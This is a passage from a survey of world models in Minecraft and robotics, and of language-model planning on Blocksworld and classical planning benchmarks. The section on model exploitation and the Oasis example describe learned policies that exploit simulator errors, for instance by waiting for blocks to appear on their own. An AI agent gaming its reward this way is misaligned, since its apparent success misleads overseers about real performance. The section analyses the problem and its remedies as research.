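On this scale, 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, so large numbers no longer overwhelm training. When returns are widely spread, the system also divides them by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. This keeps the balance between earning reward and trying new actions similar across tasks. Another adjustment stops training the state predictions once they are good enough, so that training can focus on the network's other objectives. With these changes, the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

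In Minecraft, all ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days. The papers describe 100 million steps as about 100 days of play, but at 20 steps a second they take 1,389 hours, or 58 days. Three model-free systems that played the same version of the game for as long never found a diamond.

Finding a diamond at some point in training is a low bar, however. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of games at the end of training.

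The game was also easier than the one VPT played. Blocks were made to break faster, because a policy that picks actions at random would hardly ever hold a button for hundreds of steps. The system could craft an item with a single action, while a person has to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. It received its inventory as a list of numbers. The model-free systems had the same help, so these changes don't explain DreamerV3's lead over them, but they rule out a direct comparison with VPT or with people.

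### Dreamer 4: no contact with the game before the test

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players, including their key presses and mouse movements. The system sees the normal screen and uses the normal controls. Its training has three stages:

1. A world model with 2 billion weights learns to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
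2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions and to predict reward on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore.
3. The policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied behaviour.

The third stage requires a fast simulation. Dreamer 4 learned to build each frame from random noise in four passes through the network, while standard methods of this type take 64 or more. It can therefore produce about 21 frames a second on a single GPU, slightly faster than the game runs.

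The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each system obtained each item. The other three systems only imitated people: VPT without its reinforcement learning, a system that starts from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and Dreamer 4 before its third stage.

| Item | VPT, imitation only | Gemma 3, imitation | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
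|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
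| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first system to find a diamond without playing the game during training, but it did so in only 7 of 1,000 games. The iron pickaxe is better evidence that practising in the simulation works, because practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. Practice also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

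Starting the policy from the world model helped more than imagined practice did. An imitation policy trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while one that started from the world model did so in 16.9%. Learning to predict the game had apparently produced features useful for playing it, much as predictive training helped EfficientZero and BBF on Atari.

The designers also gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 subtasks during the test, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks. It had to work out how to carry out each subtask in an unfamiliar landscape, but not which one to do next. A version of the imitation policy trained and tested without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games.

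| | Human recordings | Play in the real game | Controls | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 70,000 hours of video, about 2,000 with actions | 194,000 hours | normal | almost 20% in 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | none | 1,389 hours | simplified | 0.4% in up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | none | normal | 0.7% in 60 minutes |
| OpenAI's paid players | – | – | normal | 15% in 10 minutes |

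VPT's full version was therefore far better at finding diamonds than either version of Dreamer, but it used far more play. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's imitation-only version, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. If only the 70,000 hours left after filtering are counted, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less.

Dreamer 4 comes closer than MuZero to having a model that could be reused for a new goal. Its predictions depend on the player's actions and not on the current task, so in principle a new goal would need only a new reward predictor and more practice inside the simulation. But the diamond test used only tasks from the 20 that Dreamer 4 had trained on.

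### When practice exploits the model's mistakes

A policy that practises in a learned simulation is rewarded for whatever works there, including actions that work only because the simulation is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation, and even small errors can cause it. Suppose a player can reach a diamond through a tunnel, which works 40% of the time, or along a ledge above lava. In the real game, each step on the ledge carries a 3% risk of falling, but the model has learned a risk of 1%.

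| Route | Success in the model | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 40% | 40% |
| Ledge of 10 steps | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% | 0.97¹⁰ = 74% |
| Ledge of 50 steps | 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% | 0.97⁵⁰ = 22% |

When the ledge is short, the model's numbers are inaccurate, but it still ranks the routes correctly. When the ledge is long, practising in the simulation shifts the policy from the tunnel to the ledge. The policy's success rate rises from 40% to 61% in the simulation, but its real success rate falls from 40% to 22%.

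*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal, where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that if policies can vary continuously, some reversal always exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. In outline, if a small change to a policy improves its score in the model but worsens it in reality, the old and new policies form a reversal. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

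The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals it guarantees may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a system can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, the safe horizon is

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

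The horizon is 1/(1 − γ). For an error δ of 2 percentage points, as on the ledge, and a tolerance ε of one step's full reward, H is about 8 steps. DreamerV3's discount corresponds to 333 steps, and a guarantee over that horizon would require δ below about one in 100,000. No learned model of Minecraft is likely to be that accurate. But this is a worst-case bound, so a serious reversal beyond H is possible but not certain. Both Dreamers did improve through imagined practice.

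Their designs include several of the usual remedies. DreamerV3 uses short rollouts and keeps playing the real game as it learns, so a policy that starts to use the ledge will soon fall in the real game and provide the data to correct the model. Dreamer 4 can't collect such data, so it depends more on its penalty for departing from human behaviour. Hafner and colleagues also trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of play, without the extra successful clips they used for imitation, because those clips would have made the simulation too optimistic.

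Other methods are pessimistic about unfamiliar situations. MOReL (2020), for example, treats them as dead ends, so the policy gains nothing by going there. But a system can't discover a better strategy in situations it has learned to avoid. Some exploration methods do the opposite and reward visits to uncertain situations. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the policy and its values only on real experience and using the model just for a short search before each action. The search can still choose a bad action, but the values are then updated using the real outcome.

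### Generated worlds as training grounds

If a world model could produce any environment on request, agents could practise in far more places than researchers can build. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates varied scenes that a user can move through. The company presented it as "a new frontier for world models". Hafner and colleagues, who also work there, doubt that such models are ready to train successful agents, because the models still have trouble with the exact physics of objects and the rules of games. This is their judgement rather than a measured result. They couldn't run Genie 3 on their Minecraft tasks because its only controls are camera movement and a single "interact" button.

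To compare simulators, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks in each, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world model, 5 in the larger version of a model called Oasis, and none in one called Lucid. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. A policy trained there to build walls could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear. Dreamer 4's simulation also has faults. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

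Such simulators, if built from web video, would also have to learn what actions do, since the videos don't record any. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predicted frames scored 85% on one measure of accuracy and 100% on another. In another test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It scored 76% and 80% in two other regions with different scenery and materials, which it had seen only in video without actions. These scores measure how closely the predicted frames match real ones. In this experiment, the researchers did not train a policy in those regions to test whether it would work in the actual game.

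## Robots: new physical tasks from demonstrations or prediction

A robot that makes a mistake can break a cup or damage its own gears, while a mistake in Minecraft only wastes a little computing time. A robot also can't practise faster than real time, and someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. If each attempt and reset takes a minute, one robot can make 480 attempts in an eight-hour day and needs 21 working days for 10,000. Practising for 22 years, the amount of play in VPT's reinforcement learning stage, would not be feasible.

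Researchers can train a robot in a physics simulator first, although simulators model cloth, liquids and friction imperfectly. They can also train the robot to predict the results of its movements, or start from a policy trained on other robots and adapt it with demonstrations.

### DayDreamer: walking after an hour

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) applied Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned simulation, to four real robots. One, a four-legged robot, started on its back with an untrained network and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour. The policy trained on simulated movements while the robot collected real ones, so it got far more than a minute of practice from each minute of real movement. A model-free algorithm given the same time learned to roll over but not to stand or walk.

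The researchers then began pushing the robot. Within ten minutes, it had learned to withstand the pushes or get up quickly after a fall.

This is very fast for a robot learning from scratch, but the researchers helped by designing a reward that favoured first being upright, then standing, then moving forward. Two robot arms in the same study needed eight to ten hours to learn to move objects between bins. Each robot learned only one task, so a second would have required a new reward and more hours of practice.

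### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning towards a photograph

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, moved most of the learning to video that has nothing to do with the robot. (Yann LeCun, a co-author, has long argued for this kind of predictive model.) Their robot system, V-JEPA 2-AC, works in three stages:

1. An encoder with up to 1 billion weights learns from over 1 million hours of internet video. It turns each clip into features. Training hides parts of the clip, and a second network predicts the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones.
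2. The encoder's weights then stay fixed while a new predictor, with 300 million weights, learns from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given the features of the current image, the arm's position and a movement, it predicts the features of the next image.
3. To carry out a task, the system receives a photograph of the desired result. It searches for movements whose predicted features are close to those of the photograph.

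V-JEPA 2-AC's features, like MuZero's hidden states, can leave out unhelpful detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background. But while MuZero learns its hidden states from the reward in one game, V-JEPA 2-AC's features don't depend on a reward, so it can be given a new goal with just a new photograph.

The search draws each new batch of candidates near the best of the previous batch, as in the planners that Li and colleagues studied. Suppose an image has only two features instead of hundreds of thousands. The current image has features (0.1, 0.8) and the goal photograph has (0.9, 0.4). The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and the search keeps the best three of six candidates.

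| Candidate movement | Predicted features | Distance from goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm right, 1 cm down | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 cm left, 2 cm down | (−0.2, 0.6) | 1.3 | no |
| 5 cm right, 5 cm down | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 | yes |
| 1 cm right, 4 cm up | (0.2, 1.2) | 1.5 | no |
| 2 cm right | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.0 | no |
| 7 cm right, 6 cm down | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 | yes |

The three surviving movements average 6 cm right and 4 cm down. In this example, the predicted features for that average movement are (0.7, 0.4), which is 0.2 from the goal and closer than any of the candidates. The next round draws movements around the average and narrows the spread to that of the three survivors, 0.8 cm sideways and 2.2 cm vertically. After the last round, the robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

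Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data, and collected no further data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
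| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages ten attempts in each laboratory, so a score of 65% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. Oddly, the system did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, perhaps because the researchers gave it photographs of two intermediate stages in the longer task.

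Planning took 16 seconds per movement, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The pick-and-place tests allowed 18 movements, so moving a cup could take almost five minutes of planning. A planner using Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per movement and never completed the pick-and-place task. Some of this time may be avoidable. Li and colleagues found that several planners of this kind encode the same current image and goal again in every round. Storing those results made one planner up to 2.45 times as fast without changing its choices.

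The robot had not practiced these tasks, so the result is impressive for 62 hours of robot data. But the researchers had to find a camera position that worked, because the model infers from the image which way the arm will move. Someone also has to produce a picture of the finished task, which is difficult if nobody has done it yet.

### Policies trained on many robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, usually without simulating the results first. They learn mainly from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control. The company Physical Intelligence built one of the best-known series of these models.

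Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built *π0* by combining a pretrained vision-language model with a network that generates short sequences of movements. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering seven types of robot set-up and 68 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on about five hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. That is little compared with the pretraining, but probably much more than a person would need to learn a task such as folding laundry.

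Its successor, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), was trained on about 400 hours of demonstrations from mobile robots in around 100 homes, together with data from other robots and the web. The company then tested it in homes and with objects it had not seen, on kinds of chores it had been trained on, such as putting dishes in a sink. As the number of training homes grew to about 100, its performance approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

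A later version, π\*0.6, learned from its own attempts and from human corrections as well as demonstrations. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that this more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. Demonstrations alone had apparently left the robots too unreliable, and making them more reliable took the real-world practice that imitation was meant to avoid.

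In the *Gemini Robotics* report (2025), Google DeepMind fine-tuned its model on eight short tasks, using at most 100 demonstrations of each (15 minutes to an hour of demonstration per task). The model's success rate exceeded 70% on seven of the eight.

Adapting to another body is harder, because the same command can move two robots differently. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the small model On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2026) found in its own tests that success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate robot as the hours of data per task increased. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, so progress was rapid, but the new one still failed almost half the time on SO101 and about a quarter of the time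 on Dexmate.

The type of novelty matters too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a progress score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks:

| Test of Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Conditions like those in training | 0.83 |
| Changed appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Changed wording of instructions | 0.76 |
| New tasks | 0.70 |
| Movements adapted to new positions or objects | 0.54 |

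Changing the background had little effect on the model, but making it adapt its movements had a large effect. Pretraining on images and text can help a robot recognise a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the robot learns little from it about how much force to use or where to place its fingers.

Robots also have difficulty using five-fingered hands. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with such hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. Robots with two-fingered grippers did better on a different set of tasks, succeeding in 74.2% of attempts at general picking and placing and 89.6% at precise insertion.

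### 96% at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much higher figure, a 96% success rate, from a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The pilot used Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids running a new model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and put them in trays in the order each car required, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

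The system had almost certainly trained for this task. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) adds that DeepMind speeds up training by combining real demonstrations with thousands of simulated attempts in a digital copy of a recorded scene. The number of demonstrations behind the 96% doesn't appear to be public, so the figure is evidence of reliability after training but doesn't show how fast the system learned.

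The robots' reliability is also hard to judge. Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people helped, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, and it published no comparison with people. It is also unclear what the 96% measures. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it refers to whole trays, the robots were much more accurate.

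UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the remaining 4% would be difficult. Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. The factory result falls under the first aim, while learning an unfamiliar task quickly falls under the second.

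### Tests by outsiders

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to DeepMind's partners, which limits independent testing. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 and π0.5, and outside researchers have tested those models more thoroughly.

Wang, Leonard and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a version of π0 more than 300 times in their own laboratory, with everyday objects and instructions and no fine-tuning (*Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, 2025). It often did something sensible with objects that were unlikely to have been in its training data, but on average it got only a little over 40% of the way through a task. It sometimes froze halfway, and small changes to the wording of an instruction could greatly affect how well it did.

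Training a model for a task helps, but it may still fail often. RoboChallenge, a service that runs other people's models on real robot arms, has a set of 30 tabletop tasks with hundreds of demonstrations available for each. A fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of attempts there in late 2025, and Spirit v1.5 took the lead in January 2026 with about 50%. The 96% achieved on a factory task is much higher, but RoboChallenge's tasks are more varied and its entrants can't adjust the workplace to suit the robot.

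Simulated tests can vary one condition at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made modest changes to a popular test on which models succeeded about 95% of the time. Moving the camera or the robot's starting position could reduce success to below 30%. Some models also carried on with the original task when the instruction changed, apparently because they had learned which movements went with a scene and paid little attention to the words. A policy that scores highly on familiar scenes may therefore have memorised a good deal.

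Pretraining on many robots can still help. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, the Toyota Research Institute (2025) compared pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch, and the people running the real-robot trials didn't know which policy was in control. The pretrained policies needed three to five times less data to learn a new task to the same level. The institute was testing its own models, but the blinding makes the result more convincing than a company's demonstration video.

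### After a single demonstration

Most people could sort brackets into a tray after watching a colleague do it once. They might be slow at first, but they would know what the tray was for and would pick up a bracket they had dropped. None of the studies above tested people this way, so the size of the human lead is unknown. A person also brings years of practice with their own hands, which may be fairly equivalent to 10,000 hours of robot recordings. The number of demonstrations needed for the new task is easier to compare. The large policies typically need dozens or hundreds, while a person needs one or two.

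Robots can learn a task from one demonstration if their designers build in more structure. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into reaching the right position beside an object and then handling it. Given a new scene, the paper's system, MT3, finds the most similar stored demonstration and works out how the object's position differs. It then moves the gripper to the corresponding place and repeats the recorded motion. For example, if the robot has seen someone open one jar, it can line up its gripper with another jar and make the same turn.

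The researchers taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks this way with less than 24 hours of demonstrations, and it could also handle some new objects of the same kind. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, dividing the task in two was about ten times as data-efficient as training a single policy for the whole movement. As with BPL's pen strokes, the speed comes from a structure that people chose to suit the problem. Repeating a recorded motion works for opening a similar jar, but the robot can't respond if the lid sticks and the jar starts to turn with it.

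## Blocksworld: planning by language models when the rules are given

A robot that repeats a recorded motion can't respond to a stuck lid, partly because it can't predict what its movements will do in the new situation. Researchers in automated planning, one of the oldest branches of AI, avoid this problem by giving the program an exact description of what every action does. The program then only has to find a series of actions that reaches the goal. The standard notation for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A common example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table.

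A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of facts and actions that exist, and the task lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B stand on the table. B and C are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. There are four actions:

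| Action | Precondition (must be true before) | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | all the preconditions |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is clear and on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | all the preconditions |

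This plan reaches the goal:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order matters because a program that put A on B as soon as it could would have to take A off again before moving B. Its plan would have ten actions instead of six but would still be valid. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal is true at the end. A program called a validator can check this by stepping through the plan.

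In reinforcement learning terms, the domain is the transition rule. Blocksworld provides this rule, so it tests only planning. MuZero, by contrast, had to learn a model before its tree search could use one, and a player of an unfamiliar game has to discover the rules by acting.

### PlanBench and disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on Blocksworld problems in plain English, with the rules and a solved example in the prompt. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 tasks, and the older InstructGPT for 6.8%. GPT-4 also had trouble applying the rules. Given a state and a series of allowed actions, it described the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time.

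PlanBench also has disguised tasks. In one, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", and a block that is on another "craves" it. The prompt defines the new words as fully as the old ones. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, which searches for plans using only the formal rules.

Disguising the tasks with odd words greatly lowered language models' scores. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the normal tasks and 0.8% of the disguised ones. No ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised tasks. When the prompt included a key for translating the odd words back into blocks and hands, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. The researchers concluded that such models retrieve something close to what they have seen in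 training, and do not reason about the problem. People would probably make more mistakes with the odd words too, so a moderate drop would show little, but a drop to almost nothing is strong evidence that the models depended on familiar wording.

### External checkers and o1

Kambhampati and his colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo approach, a model proposes a plan, an external checker tests it, and the model tries again with the checker's list of errors. For example, if the model stacked A on B and then tried to pick up B, the checker would report that B isn't clear. The system returns only plans that have passed, so when it fails, it gives no answer instead of a wrong one. In earlier tests, this approach had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld tasks.

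OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better without a checker:

| Blocksworld tasks | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, normal names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same, random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, plans of at least 20 steps | – | 23.6% |

The recovery was partial, as disguise still cut o1-preview's score by about half. Longer plans lowered it more. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 tasks impossible, for instance by requiring block C to be on D and D to be on C at once. The model identified 27% of these tasks as impossible and produced a full plan for 54%. Its reasoning in one answer was that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C.

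Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. On tasks with normal names, o1-preview took 40 seconds per task and cost about $42 per 100 tasks. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), ran reasoning models in a loop with a checker, which further improved their results and restored the guarantee that any plan the system returns is correct.

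### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The poor result on longer plans might have been a weakness of one early model or a limit of reasoning models in general. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, argued for a general limit. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

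- Blocks World, as above.
- Tower of Hanoi, which means moving a stack of n disks to another peg without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one gap. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

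On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

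Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the answer would need about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original paper had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures.

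In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, which need only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move came after about 40. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 moves. In response to the test in which models wrote programs, Shojaee and colleagues said that standard solutions probably appear in the models' training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning through the puzzle.

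Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before reaching the output limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. That may explain an unfinished answer, but not a wrong move a sixth of the way through. Small errors adding up over a long answer explain this better, but probably not completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means a 95% success rate, the same error rate per move would give 66% with eight disks, which take 255 moves (0.95 to the power 255/31). But almost all the solutions it tried in its reasoning at that size were wrong.

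The collapse was therefore real for these models, although the original paper overstated the evidence for it. Tests of models from early 2025 can't establish the much stronger claim of a fundamental barrier. It is also unclear how much of the failure was in planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that language models need two separate abilities to plan: working out what a single action does, and judging which states are reachable. A model with the Hanoi algorithm in its prompt mainly needs the first, because the algorithm specifies which moves to make.

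### 360 new tasks against the best planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test, later adding models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard tasks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan.

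Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task. LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, solved 204 of the 360 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the competition, solved 227 and 234. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
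|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (passengers in a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
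| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none of the disguised versions. The models of 2025 and 2026 produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5 for the lift problem. Plans this long are hard to reconcile with a general barrier at a few dozen moves, although the test didn't include Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing.

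Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and also did worse in Miconic, Sokoban and Transport. Its biggest advantage was in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156. Each task was attempted only once, so another run could easily change the 11-task gap. The results support the view that the best model now performs about as well as classical planners on this set of tasks, but they are weak evidence that it performs better.

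Newer models handled disguised tasks much better than those tested in PlanBench. Disguising the tasks lowered GPT-5's score by about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. However, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original task. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, such as Sokoban's grid with objects to push, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training.

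Recognition can't explain most of its success, because it never identified the other four domains and did almost as well there as with normal names. In fact, it lost seven tasks overall in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't. (It may have recognised a domain without writing so, which would weaken this argument.)

The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and they typically solve such tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models in the study, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

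The test accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, even when part of a tower was already correct. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

### Shortest plans

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig certain blocks out of their towers and stack them. The model found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 such blocks. The planner LAMA failed or produced increasingly long plans beyond about 25 such blocks, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the tasks.

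The comparison favours the model, however. The classical planners had 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa's study. The tasks were also unusually simple in structure. Each tower contained at most one of the blocks to be stacked, so digging out one never interfered with another. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

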